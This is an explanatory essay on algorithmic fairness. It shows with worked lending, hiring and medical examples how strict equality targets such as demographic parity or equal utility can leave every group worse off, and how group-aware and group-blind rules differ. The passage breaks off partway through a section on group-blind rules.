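# When Strict Equality Between Groups Leaves Every Group Worse Off, and How to Choose a Fairness Definition

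## Equality targets, group utility and what it means for every group to lose

Banks, employers, universities and hospitals use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job, a place or a follow-up scan. The results often differ between demographic groups, and researchers in algorithmic fairness have proposed many rules to limit the difference. The strictest rules require some measure, such as the share of applicants approved, to be the same for every group.

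People usually adopt an equality target to help the group that does worse, but it can leave both groups with less than they had before. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, proved that this can happen when the fairness requirement on a common type of classifier is tightened, and *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) reported the same for policies that maximise welfare under a fairness constraint.

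### Rates, gaps and tolerance

The simplest measure is the selection rate, the share of a group's members who receive the favourable decision. If a firm interviews 40 of its 100 female applicants, their selection rate is 40%. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups. Equal opportunity requires equality only among the qualified: of the applicants who would in fact repay the loan or do the job well, the same share must get the favourable decision in each group. Computer scientists call that share the true positive rate, or recall. Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, write S for the group, Y for the true outcome (1 if qualified) and Ŷ for the decision (1 if favourable), which gives:

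- demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1)
- equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = 1)

The advantaged group is the one with the higher rate before any rule applies, and the other is the disadvantaged group. A group can be advantaged on one measure and disadvantaged on another.

The name "equal opportunity" is a little unfortunate, because the political idea of equality of opportunity is older and wider. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of Fairness and Machine Learning, describes a narrow version, in which decision-makers should treat similar people similarly, and a broad one, in which society should let people of similar ability and ambition reach similar outcomes. The technical measure captures neither version, since it only compares one rate between groups for one kind of decision.

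Hu and Chen put nearly all such requirements into a single inequality:

|E[g | group 1] − E[g | group 0]| ≤ ε

Here g is a quantity measured for each person, and E is its average over the group members who are counted. If g is the decision, the inequality expresses demographic parity when everyone is counted and equal opportunity when only the qualified are. If g is the model's error about a person, it expresses equal error rates. If g is what the person gains or loses from the decision, it expresses an equal-utility target.

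The tolerance ε is the largest gap the rule permits. With ε at 0.05, selection rates of 40% and 45% pass. With ε at zero, the rule is a strict equality target. Exact equality often reduces accuracy substantially and typically can't be achieved with finite data, as Yang and colleagues point out, so designers tend to accept a small gap and lower ε when they want to be "more fair". A minimum-rate constraint instead sets a floor that every group's rate must reach, without requiring equal rates.

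The inequality limits only the difference between groups, not the level of the rate. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, note that a classifier satisfies demographic parity if it approves everyone, no one, or any share in between, provided the share is the same in each group. Closing the gap on one measure can also change the gap on another. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) tested models on deliberately disturbed inputs and found that tightening the limit on the gap in selection rates shifted the true positive rates of men and women by different amounts. For one model, the initial gap in true positive rates was 17.32 percentage points and the relative shift was 20.30, so the gap reversed and ended at 2.97 points in the other direction. Measuring only the gap in selection rates, which shrank, would not have revealed this reversal.

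*Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) distinguishes group-aware rules, which may use a person's group membership when making a decision, from group-blind rules, which may not. If two applicants from different groups have identical records, a group-aware rule can accept one and reject the other because of their groups, while a group-blind rule must treat them alike. A group-blind rule can still be designed to promote demographic parity, for instance by giving less weight to a feature on which the groups differ. Laws against disparate treatment often require group-blind rules in credit and employment, while some medical uses permit group-aware ones.

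### Group utility

Group utility measures how well off the decisions leave a group. It is the average benefit, minus harm, to the group's members. Hu and Chen use the simplest version, in which a favourable decision is worth 1 and an unfavourable one 0, so a group's utility is its selection rate. This is reasonable for a good that helps whoever receives it.

A borrower who defaults may end up worse off than if the bank had refused the loan, so a higher approval rate can lower a group's utility. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) criticizes the standard fairness criteria for considering only decisions or only true outcomes. It proposes comparing the groups' expected utilities instead, with the standard criteria as special cases. Accuracy can also be a poor measure of utility. For a cancer that affects fewer than 1% of people, a program that always answers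 "no cancer" is over 99% accurate but useless to the people who have it. Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore treat recall as more informative in screening, since a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary scan.

### What "affirmative action" means here

Here, "strict-equality affirmative action" means a policy that forces a chosen measure to be exactly equal across groups in order to help a disadvantaged group. The term is not standard, and computer scientists use "affirmative action" differently from everyone else.

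Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, define the affirmative action constraint as equal selection rates between two groups, which is demographic parity. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) distinguishes the two terms. It uses "affirmative action" to cover quotas and other ways of promoting low-income or minority candidates, and treats demographic parity as the strongest of the conditions that bring selection rates close together.

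In ordinary speech, "affirmative action" may not imply a goal of equality. The entry *Affirmative Action* (2001) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the term as "positive steps taken to increase the representation of women and minorities" where institutions have historically excluded them. A firm that raises the share of women among its engineers from 10% to 15% has taken such steps but is still far from parity. An older edition of the entry, which describes how US courts, legislatures and executive departments made and applied rules requiring affirmative action, also has no equality target in its definition. *Reconciling Concern for Fair Equality of Opportunity and Strong Affirmative Action* uses the philosopher Pojman's distinction between weak forms, such as wider advertising and targeted recruitment, and strong ones, such as quotas and preferential hiring. *Teaching Affirmative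 Action* (2018), on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), treats the term as covering two entirely different policies, one of which is purely procedural and aims to have applicants judged on merit whatever their identity.

Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, use affirmative action to make nearly the opposite point from Mouzannar and colleagues. They argue that most research on the trade-off between fairness and accuracy models fairness as strict equality, making some metric as equal as possible across groups, and rarely defends that choice. They treat affirmative action as the clearest case where fairness and equality differ. When a group still bears the effects of past injustice, fairness may call for corrective action that treats groups differently. Opponents of affirmative action object that it does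 not compare test scores and grades point for point. Cooper and Abrams suggest in reply that scores may be a noisier signal for applicants who had fewer opportunities, so a point-for-point comparison may not treat applicants equally.

One camp treats affirmative action as a model equality constraint, while the other thinks equality constraints cannot express it. Much of this conflict goes away once we specify what should be equal. When groups have different score distributions, a policy cannot have both a common cutoff and a common selection rate, but it can give up the common cutoff to equalize selection rates. Cooper and Abrams seem to go too far in concluding that parity measures in general cannot capture corrective action, because demographic parity will often require such action.

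Their criticism applies more strongly to equal opportunity, their main example. That measure is calculated only from people recorded as qualified in the data. US lenders who practised redlining marked creditworthy Black applicants as likely defaulters. A lender using such records could satisfy equal opportunity exactly and still refuse those applicants.

### When one group loses and when all of them do

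An outcome is Pareto-dominated when another available outcome is better for at least one party and worse for none. It is strongly dominated when the other outcome is better for every party. In an invented example, selection benefits whoever receives it, and without any rule an employer selects 60% of the advantaged group and 40% of the disadvantaged group. All four outcomes below satisfy demographic parity with a tolerance of zero.

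| Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | The disadvantaged group gained and nobody lost (levelling up) |
| 50% | 50% | One group gained what the other lost |
| 40% | 40% | The advantaged group lost and nobody gained (weak levelling down) |
| 30% | 30% | Both groups lost (strong levelling down) |

Considering only the two groups, the original outcome of 60% and 40% dominates the third outcome and strongly dominates the fourth. The third and fourth outcomes are both called levelling down, a term from philosophy, where levelling down is a well-known objection to valuing equality for its own sake.

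Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate the weak form with an imaginary lung cancer screening system that misses more cancers in Black patients than in white ones. The designers first relabel as "high risk" some of the Black patients whom the model rated "low risk" with least confidence. This catches more cancers but raises more false alarms, and the designers continue until further false alarms would be unacceptable. They can close the remaining gap in recall by relabelling some white patients from high risk to low risk. This makes recall equal, but the system then misses more cancers in white patients, and no Black patient is better off.

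Definitions of levelling down differ. Yang and colleagues use the term when fairness comes from making "one or both groups worse off", which would include the second row of the table. Here it covers only cases where the disadvantaged group gains nothing. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, distinguishes this weak form from the "stronger condition" that every group loses, and found something close to the strong form in models trained on US census survey data. One method, which gives each group its own cutoffs to equalise error rates, lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both in the population as a whole and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. Tomar's own selection rule would have rejected nearly all of these configurations for losing too much accuracy, so the result is better evidence that the strong form is possible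 than that careful auditors would accept it. It also concerns accuracy, which is only a rough guide to utility.

"Worse off" needs a baseline too. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) uses a model trained with no fairness rule as its baseline, and counts a method as harmless only if no group's average error is higher than it was under that model. Hu and Chen instead compare how groups fare under a tighter tolerance and a looser one. The two tests can give different results, because a group may lose when the tolerance ε falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and still do better than it would with no fairness rule.

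All of these claims are about group averages. Suppose the number of people selected from a group of 100 falls from 40 to 30. Ten people may have lost their places, or fifteen may have lost theirs while five others got in. The group is worse off either way, but in the second case five of its members are better off. *Online Learning with Multiple Fairness Regularizers via Graph-Structured Feedback* (2025) describes group fairness as only an average guarantee for the individuals inside a group. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) adds that measures built on group means do not rule out "fairness gerrymandering", where the named groups look equal but a subgroup inside them does badly. Hu and Chen state the Pareto principle (that a planner should prefer whatever everyone prefers) in terms of individuals, but they apply it to two group averages and the decision-maker.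 An outcome that is worse for both averages may still be better for some people.

A third quantity is the decision-maker's own profit or accuracy. Unlike the other two, it never improves under a constraint over a single round of decisions, and it usually worsens, because a constraint can only shrink the set of rules to choose from. This loss doesn't show whether any group is better or worse off. Hu and Chen found ranges of ε in which tightening the target raises the learner's loss while every individual's decision stays the same.

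The decision-maker's interests do, however, help settle where the common rate ends up. In the model of Mouzannar and colleagues an institution can see exactly who is qualified. It gains u(1) from each qualified person it selects, and u(0), which is zero or negative, from each unqualified one. Left alone it selects all the qualified and nobody else. Say this means 60% of the advantaged group and 40% of an equally large disadvantaged group, and now impose demographic parity. The institution could settle at 40% for both by turning away a third of the qualified people in the advantaged group. To raise the common rate from there, it must take in qualified people from the advantaged group and, in equal numbers, unqualified people from the other. With g as the advantaged group's share of the population, this is worth doing only if

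g · u(1) + (1 − g) · u(0) > 0

If the institution gains 1 from a qualified recruit and loses 2 from an unqualified one, the sum is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The rate stays at 40%, which is weak levelling down. If it loses only 0.5 from an unqualified recruit, the sum is +0.25 and the rate rises to 60% for both groups, with a third of the unqualified members of the disadvantaged group selected. Whether those people benefit depends on how selection affects someone who is not ready for it. Strong levelling down cannot arise in a single round of this model when utility means the selection rate, because the institution knows who is qualified, may treat the groups differently, and has no reason to turn away a qualified member of the disadvantaged group.

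## A lending example: equal utility and demographic parity compared

Some loans harm the borrower, so a strict equality target in lending can lower the utility of both groups in a single round of decisions. The choice between demographic parity and equal utility as the target then also matters.

This example uses invented round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, and the lender can tell which of three types each applicant is.

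| Type | Number in A | Number in B | Lender's gain per loan | Borrower's gain per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 50 | 30 | +1 | +1 |
| M | 10 | 10 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| L | 40 | 60 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

Borrowers of types M and L tend to default, so a loan leaves them worse off on average. An applicant without a loan gets 0. A group's utility is the sum of its members' gains divided by 100. Under each rule the lender makes the most profitable choice that the rule permits, with these results:

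| Rule | Utility of A | Utility of B | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.50 | 0.30 | 80 |
| Demographic parity, group-aware, ε = 0 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 61 |
| Equal utility, group-aware, ε = 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 60 |
| Either target, group-blind, ε = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either target, group-blind, ε = 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 40 |

With no constraint, the lender approves only the 80 H applicants. Each loan earns the lender 1, so its profit is 80, and the utilities are 50/100 for A and 30/100 for B. H loans benefit both the borrower and the lender, and other loans hurt both, so A, B and the lender already have the most that any lending rule could give them. B has less than A only because fewer of its applicants are of type H. No equality target can improve on this outcome, but the two targets harm different people by different amounts.

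### When the rule may use group membership

Under demographic parity the lender has to pick one approval rate for both groups. Suppose it starts at zero and goes up.

- Up to 30%, each extra percentage point adds one H borrower in each group and brings in 2.
- Between 30% and 40%, B has no H applicants left. Each point adds an H borrower in A (+1) and an M borrower in B (−0.9), for a net gain of 0.1.
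- Beyond 40%, the next applicant in B is an L, and each point loses at least 0.5.

The lender stops at approving 40% of each group. In A it approves 40 H applicants, for a utility of 0.40 and a profit of 40. In B it approves 30 H and 10 M applicants, for a utility of (30 − 5)/100 = 0.25 and a profit of 30 − 9 = 21. Both groups are worse off than with no rule, which is strong levelling down.

Group A is worse off because the lender turns away ten people who would have repaid, and group B is worse off because ten of its members get loans that harm them. Everyone in B who had a loan before still has one. B's approval rate has risen from 30% to 40%, so a regulator who looked only at approval rates would count the change as a success for B.

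The two groups also lose utility at different tolerances. With no rule, the gap in approval rates is 20 points. As ε falls from 0.20 to 0.10, the lender narrows the gap by lending to B's M applicants, because it loses 0.9 on each and would lose 1 by turning away an H applicant in A. At ε = 0.10, the utilities of A and B are 0.50 and 0.25, and only B has lost. Below that, no M applicants are left, so the lender turns away H applicants in A, and only A loses. Someone who compared each tolerance only with the one before it would see one group lose at a time and miss that the two steps together leave both groups worse off.

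No lending rule can raise B's utility above 0.30, because only its 30 H applicants gain from a loan, so the equal-utility target can be met only by lowering A's. The lender could turn away 20 of A's H applicants, which would cost it 20, or keep them all and make 40 harmful loans to A's M and L applicants, which would cost it 54. It chooses the first option. Each group then has 30 H borrowers and a utility of 0.30, and the lender earns 30 from each. A loses and B gains nothing, which is weak levelling down. If M loans lost the lender less than 0.5 each, it would earn more by lending to A's M applicants than by turning away H applicants, purely because the harm to the M applicants would bring A's average down.

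Neither target is better for both groups. Group A is better off under demographic parity (0.40 against 0.30), and group B is better off under equal utility (0.30 against 0.25). The lender earns one more unit of profit under demographic parity. The equal-utility outcome also satisfies demographic parity, since the lender approves 30% of each group. The lender could therefore have chosen that outcome under demographic parity, but chose the more profitable one.

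A rule that only maximized the worse-off group's utility would leave the lender's original choice unchanged, because B's utility is already as high as it can be. Similarly, *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) shows that a Rawlsian rule, which focuses on the worse-off group, lowers no group's acceptance rate, whereas an egalitarian rule can equalize rates by accepting fewer people from the advantaged group.

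The result for demographic parity depends on the chosen numbers. If an M loan cost the lender more than 1, the lender would lend to only 30% of each group, and demographic parity would give the same result as equal utility. If M and L loans both cost it less than 1, it would lend to 50% of each group, so A would keep its 0.50 and B would fall to 0.20. Both groups lose only when the shared lending rate falls between their original rates. That is probably the usual case when applicants come in many grades of risk, because the lender then meets the target partly by adding slightly unprofitable borrowers in one group and partly by dropping slightly profitable ones in the other. Whether M borrowers gain or lose from a loan matters more than the lender's costs. If a loan were worth +0.5 to an M borrower, demographic parity would raise B to 0.35, as its supporters hoped.

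Baumann (2025) describes a medical case with the same pattern in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*. A hospital has a costly drug that eases a cancer patient's last year unless it causes side effects. A patient on the drug loses 0.8 years of healthy life if side effects occur and none otherwise, while a patient without the drug loses 0.4. The hospital treats patients whose chance of avoiding side effects is above 50%, the point above which the drug reduces their expected loss. Fewer minority patients are above that threshold. To equalise treatment rates, the hospital may treat some minority patients below 50% and refuse some majority patients above it. A minority patient with a 40% chance then expects to lose 0.48 years instead of 0.40, and a majority patient with a 60% chance expects to lose 0.40 instead of 0.32. Baumann concludes that equal treatment rates could leave both groups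 worse off.

### When one rule must serve both groups

A group-blind lender can treat applicants differently only by type. Let h, m and l be the shares of H, M and L applicants that it approves, the same in both groups. The two groups together have 80 H, 20 M and 100 L applicants, so

profit = 80h − 18m − 150l

The gap between the groups is

- in approval rates: (0.5h + 0.1m + 0.4l) − (0.3h + 0.1m + 0.6l) = 0.2(h − l)
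- in utility: (0.5h − 0.05m − 0.2l) − (0.3h − 0.05m − 0.3l) = 0.2h + 0.1l

Strict demographic parity requires h = l, so the lender must approve L applicants at the same rate as H applicants. Its profit is then −70h − 18m, which is negative if it makes any loans, so it makes none and everyone gets 0.

Strict equal utility also leads to no lending, but for a different reason. The gap 0.2h + 0.1l is zero only if h and l are both zero. Lending to H applicants favours A, which has more of them. Lending to L applicants widens the gap further, because those loans harm the borrowers and B has more L applicants. M applicants are equally common in both groups, so lending to them doesn't affect the gap, but it harms both the borrowers and the lender.

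Under demographic parity, the lender could make useful loans but prefers not to. If it approved every H and L applicant and no M applicant, A would get 0.30, B would get 0, and the lender would lose 70. A government that covered this loss could make A better off than with no lending and leave B no worse off. Under equal utility, a subsidy would achieve nothing because the rule allows no beneficial loans, even from a charity.

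A small tolerance restores part of the lending. With ε = 0.10, demographic parity becomes h − l ≤ 0.5. Raising h and l together still loses money, so the lender sets l and m to zero and approves half the H applicants, perhaps by lottery. A then has a utility of 0.25, B has 0.15, and the lender makes a profit of 40. Equal utility becomes 0.2h + 0.1l ≤ 0.10, and the best choice is again h = 0.5. For any ε up to 0.20, both targets give A a utility of 2.5ε, B a utility of 1.5ε and the lender a profit of 400ε. Lowering ε therefore reduces both utilities and the profit in proportion, and B's utility falls from 0.30 at ε = 0.20 to zero at ε = 0.

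Group-blindness isn't harmful by itself here, since the lender's unconstrained rule was already blind, but it can be in other populations. *Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2019) gives an example in which a feature goes with a two-thirds chance of repayment in one group and a one-third chance in the other. A lender that needs a 60% chance of repayment to break even would lend to half of each group if it could see membership. Without that information, it estimates a 50% chance for every applicant and lends to nobody. That lender stops because it lacks information, while the lender in the constructed example has all the information it needs and stops because of the equality target.

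### When the two targets coincide

In the row with ε = 0.10 the two targets gave identical results because the lender approved only H applicants, for whom a loan is always worth 1. Baumann, Hertweck, Loi and Heitz state the general condition in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*. They assign a utility to each combination of decision and outcome: w₁₁ for someone who gets the loan and would repay, w₁₀ for someone who gets it and would default, and w₀₁ and w₀₀ for the same two people without a loan. Demographic parity and equal utility are the same requirement if

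- a loan is worth the same whatever the outcome (w₁₁ = w₁₀), and so is a refusal (w₀₁ = w₀₀)
- a loan and a refusal are not worth the same as each other
- these values are the same in both groups
- everyone in the group counts, and not only, say, the people who would repay.

The proof is short. Write w₁ for the value of a loan and w₀ for the value of a refusal. A group's average utility is then

w₀ + (w₁ − w₀) · P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s)

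where P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s) is the selection rate in group s. The only part that can differ between groups is the selection rate, so equal utilities mean equal rates and the reverse. The same formula covers a tolerance. The gap in utility is |w₁ − w₀| times the gap in selection rates, so if a loan is worth 5,000 more than a refusal to everybody, a gap of 4 percentage points in approvals is a gap of 200 in average utility.

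The lending example breaks the first condition, since a loan is worth +1 to people who repay and −0.5 to people who tend not to. *When fairness metrics fail* (Fadina and Schmidt, 2024) gives a mortgage example where the condition fails by a large amount. After ten years, a borrower who repays has 310,000, a borrower who defaults has 160,000, and an applicant without a mortgage has 190,000. The bank approves 80% of each group, so demographic parity holds exactly. Of those approved, 95% repay in one group and 90% in the other, which is 76% and 72% of all applicants in each group. The gap in average utility is therefore 150,000 × (0.76 − 0.72) = 6,000. The figures are illustrative, but they show how a modest difference in default rates can lead to a noticeable difference in wealth even when approval rates are equal.

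Sometimes no selection rate is high enough to close the gap. In Fadina and Schmidt's college example, a completed degree is worth 170,000 and anything else is worth nothing. The college admits 80% of each group, but 90% of the advantaged group's students finish their degrees and only 70% of the disadvantaged group's do, which leaves a utility gap of 27,200. To equalise utility through admissions alone, the college would have to admit about 103% of the disadvantaged group. Admitting all of them would still leave a gap of 3,400, which the college could close only by admitting fewer people from the other group. B's ceiling of 0.30 in the lending example creates the same problem. Fadina and Schmidt suggest working on completion rates instead, which seems right, since completion is what differs between the groups.

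Some evidence also contradicts the condition that a refusal is worth the same in both groups. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) trained lending models under three parity criteria, one of them equal approval rates, and measured how much effort rejected applicants would need to win approval later. Rejected women needed more effort than rejected men under every criterion, although men and women in the data had similar default rates and credit scores. If a refusal harms women more, equal approval rates don't give equal utility even when every loan is worth the same. The paper measured only effort, so it doesn't show how large the difference in utility would be.

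Equal utility and demographic parity differ even more when being selected is itself a burden. *Signed Exposure* (2026) studies algorithms that direct attention at people, where that attention can harm them. Suppose that one group bears less of the burden per head than the other when there is no rule, but would bear more under equal selection. The paper proves that for a fixed total amount of attention, exactly one policy of the kind it considers equalises the burden, and that this policy lies strictly between the no-rule policy and equal selection.

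### When the regulator assumes the wrong utilities

Equal opportunity, which equalises approval rates among people who would repay, would not have changed the lender's decisions in the constructed example, because the lender already chooses to give a loan to every H applicant in both groups. But equal opportunity also makes assumptions. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* spells out that, for credit, it assumes a loan is worth the same to everyone who repays it and that what happens to people who default doesn't count.

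Ben-Porat and colleagues examine what can go wrong when such an assumption is false. A regulator usually can't observe how much people value a loan, and has to guess. In their example everybody gains equally from a loan, whether or not they repay, but the regulator imposes equal opportunity. The bank gains 1 from a loan that the borrower repays and loses 2 from one that defaults, so it lends only where the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. Scaled to 84 applicants in each group, the numbers who would repay are:

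| Credit grade | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 21 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| Middle | 21 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Bottom | 7 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

With no rule, the bank lends to the top two grades in group 0 and the top grade in group 1. Group 0 gets 56 loans and group 1 gets 28, so group 1 is disadvantaged by loan count. But the regulator looks at approvals among people who would repay. The bank approves 42 of 49 such people in group 0 and all 28 in group 1, so group 0 is disadvantaged by that measure.

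The bank can equalise the two shares in two ways. It can lend to the whole bottom grade of group 0, where 7 people would repay and 21 would default, at a loss of 35. Or it can refuse 4 of the 28 safe borrowers in group 1, which costs it only 4, so it does that. Both shares are now six-sevenths, which meets the regulator's target exactly, but the disadvantaged group, group 1, has gone from 28 loans to 24, or from 1/3 of its members to 2/7. Group 0 still has its 56 loans, so nobody has gained and the real gap is wider than before.

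The correct target here would have been demographic parity, because a loan is worth the same to everyone. Using the right utilities would have protected group 1, the disadvantaged group, from a loss, but would not have made it better off. All of group 1's remaining applicants would default, so the bank would have met the target by cutting group 0 from 56 loans to 28.

Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that this protection holds in general when the bank may use group membership. For each group, the bank's profit plotted against the group's utility has a single peak or plateau, at the level the bank would choose without the equal-utility constraint. If the common level were below both peaks, the bank could earn more from both groups by raising it, and if it were above both, by lowering it. The bank therefore settles between the peaks, and the disadvantaged group can't end up with less utility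 than it had before the constraint. In the constructed lending example, the peaks are at 0.30 and 0.50, and the lender settles at 0.30.

The result extends to regulators who misjudge the groups' utilities. The target still can't hurt the disadvantaged group, provided the assumed and real utilities agree on which group is disadvantaged. If they disagree, as in the example with 84 applicants, the target can't help the group that is really disadvantaged and may hurt it. A regulator who knows roughly how far off the assumed utilities might be can check for agreement in advance. If every assumed utility is within a factor α of the real one, they agree whenever one group's assumed utility is more than α² times the other's. For guesses within 20% (α = 1.2), that means a ratio above 1.44.

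Demographic parity lowers B's utility from 0.30 to 0.25 in the constructed example, even though B is the disadvantaged group by both approval rate and utility. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that no borrower expects to lose from a loan. The proof shows that everyone in the disadvantaged group who had a loan keeps it and that others may get one. Under the theorem's assumption, the extra loans can't lower the group's utility, but B's ten M borrowers expect to lose from theirs. Ben-Porat and colleagues say in their conclusion that allowing negative expected utilities leaves their statements unchanged, but that can't be right for this theorem.

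Their defence of the assumption is that no rational person applies for a loan they expect to leave them worse off, which is a fair challenge to the constructed example. If its M and L applicants knew their prospects and stayed away, the lender could approve everyone who did apply, and both targets would hold among applicants with no trade-off. The harm to B therefore depends on people misjudging their chances of repaying, or having no good way to know them, and on how bad default is. On Fadina and Schmidt's mortgage figures, which assume that the house gains a third in value, default costs a borrower 30,000 compared with having no mortgage, and repaying gains 120,000. A mortgage is then worth having for anyone with more than a 20% chance of repaying, and a bank that loosened its standards slightly to reach parity would help most of the people it added.

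## Why it matters whether the rule may use group membership

In the lending example, strict demographic parity left both groups with some useful loans when the lender could use group membership, and with none when it couldn't. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that a group-aware rule that meets its target at the lowest cost never lowers both groups' rates, while a group-blind one sometimes does.

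Their theorems describe the best possible classifier, the one whose mistakes do the least damage overall while the gap stays within ε. No training method can do better within that limit, so any harm this classifier does comes from the fairness requirement, not from scarce data or poor training. The theorems cover demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality, which requires equal false positive rates. A group's false positive rate is the share of its unqualified members who get the favourable decision.

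### Group-aware rules

Let η be the chance that a person is qualified, given everything the rule may use. Approving an unqualified person costs c, and refusing a qualified one costs 1 − c. With no constraint, the best rule approves everyone whose η is above c. Demographic parity replaces this single cutoff with two. If group 1 is the advantaged group, they are

- for group 1: c + λ / P(S = 1)
- for group 0: c − λ / P(S = 0)

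Here λ is the rate at which mistakes increase as the gap narrows below ε. It is zero if the gap was already within ε. The formula divides λ by the group's share of the population because one more approval changes a small group's rate more than a large group's. If group 1 makes up 80% of applicants, c is 0.5 and λ is 0.04, the cutoff is 0.55 for group 1 and 0.30 for the other group. For the other two targets, the correction also depends on η, but the cutoff still rises for the advantaged group and falls for the disadvantaged one.

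The equalised rates therefore move in opposite directions, or one of them doesn't change. To see why both can't fall, suppose the best constrained rule lowered both. The designer could then raise both by the same small amount. The gap would stay the same, and the people let back in would be worth approving, so the new rule would be better than the supposed best. The same argument in reverse shows that both rates can't rise. Lowering ε only moves the rates further in the same directions.

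This protects the disadvantaged group only on the measure that the target equalises. In the example with 84 applicants per group, equal opportunity treated the group with fewer loans as advantaged, and that group lost four loans. Under predictive equality, the "disadvantaged" group is the one whose unqualified members get fewer approvals, and the theorem guarantees that they get at least as many as before. The group may not want these approvals if they are for loans that end in default.

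A second theorem concerns precision, the share of approved people who are qualified. Lowering the cutoff for the disadvantaged group adds people who are less likely to be qualified than anyone the rule already approved, so the group's precision falls or stays the same. Raising the cutoff for the advantaged group removes the approved members who are least likely to be qualified, so its precision rises or stays the same.

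In the lending example, B's extra loans went to its less qualified applicants, which is how approval rates could converge, as the first theorem requires, while both groups' utility fell.

How often this happens depends on where borrowers break even. If a borrower gains g by repaying and loses d by defaulting, a loan is worth having when η is above d / (g + d). If this break-even point equals the lender's original cutoff c, everyone in the advantaged group who loses a loan under the constraint was above it, and everyone in the disadvantaged group who gets one because of the constraint is below it. Both groups must then lose if both rates change. Baumann's hospital is an example, because it treated exactly the patients whom the drug would help on balance. In Fadina and Schmidt's mortgage example, borrowers break even at only 20%, so the disadvantaged group can gain.

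The original cutoff already minimised the loss from mistakes within each group, so moving it in either direction increases that loss. A group-aware rule that moves the cutoff for both groups therefore makes decisions less accurate for both, even though one group gets more approvals.

### Where the law requires blindness

US law forbids group-aware rules in many of the settings where people most want equality. In lending, the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) bars creditors from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a transaction, unless another law permits or requires it. Special purpose credit programs, which extend credit to disadvantaged groups, had been one exception. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a regulation that stops lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for these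 programs. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the regulation also removes liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for disparate impact, meaning neutral practices that affect groups differently. US lenders therefore have less legal reason to pursue an equality target, even with a blind rule. On 29 October 2026, two organisations sued to overturn the changes, as Rouzer reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

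In hiring, the U.S. Code (2011) bars employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cutoffs for them, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. That rules out the pair of cutoffs above wherever η comes from such a test. For college admissions, *Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites the Supreme Court's decision in Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard, after which colleges may not use an applicant's race as an input.

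Some organisations cannot use group membership in their rule because they don't know who belongs to which group. European data protection law restricts collecting this information, and applicants may decline to give it.

### Group-blind rules and masked candidates

A group-blind rule can't have a cutoff for each group. It can only shift the cutoff according to how typical of a group a person's features look. For demographic parity, the best blind rule approves people with features x if

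η(x) > c + λ · ν(x), where ν(x) = P(S = 1 | x) / P(S = 1) − P(S = 0 | x) / P(S = 0)

The quantity ν is positive for a profile more common in group 1, negative for one more common in group 0, and zero for one equally common in both. Equal opportunity uses the same comparison among qualified people only, and predictive equality uses it among unqualified people only. If the groups are equally large and 70% of the people with some profile belong to group 1, ν is 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8. If λ is 0.1, the cutoff for that profile rises by 0.08.

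It rises for everyone with the profile, including the 30% who belong to group 0. Yang and colleagues call these people masked candidates because they belong to one group but resemble the other. Masked candidates get the adjustment meant for the group they resemble, which penalizes those from the disadvantaged group and helps those from the advantaged one.

An invented hiring example shows how much this can matter. Each group has 100 applicants, and the employer can see only their work records.

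| Profile | Number in group 1 | Number in group 0 | Chance of being qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken work history | 50 | 20 | 52% |
| Trade certificate | 10 | 25 | 90% |
| Neither | 40 | 55 | 10% |

The employer considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so c is 0.5 and the employer hires everyone with either of the first two profiles. This means hiring 60% of group 1 and 45% of group 0. We now require the employer to satisfy strict demographic parity.

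If the employer may use group membership, it turns away 15 of the 50 people in group 1 with unbroken work histories. Both rates are then 45%. Turning each of these people away raises the chance of a mistake from 48% to 52%, so the expected number of mistakes goes up by only 0.6. Group 0 gains nothing, so this is weak levelling down.

A blind employer has to refuse people with unbroken work histories without regard to group. Of every seven it refuses, five come from group 1 and two from group 0, which narrows the gap by three points. Closing the full 15 points takes 35 refusals, 25 in group 1 and 10 in group 0, and leaves both hiring rates at 35%. Group 0, the disadvantaged group, goes from 45 hires to 35, and the ten people no longer hired are all masked candidates. The alternative, hiring all 95 people with neither qualification, would add 76 expected mistakes, compared with 1.4 for the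 refusals.

### When both rates fall and when both rise

The blind designer narrows the gap by changing the cheapest decisions first. The cost of changing the decision for a profile, per unit of gap closed, is

ζ(x) = (η(x) − c) / ν(x)

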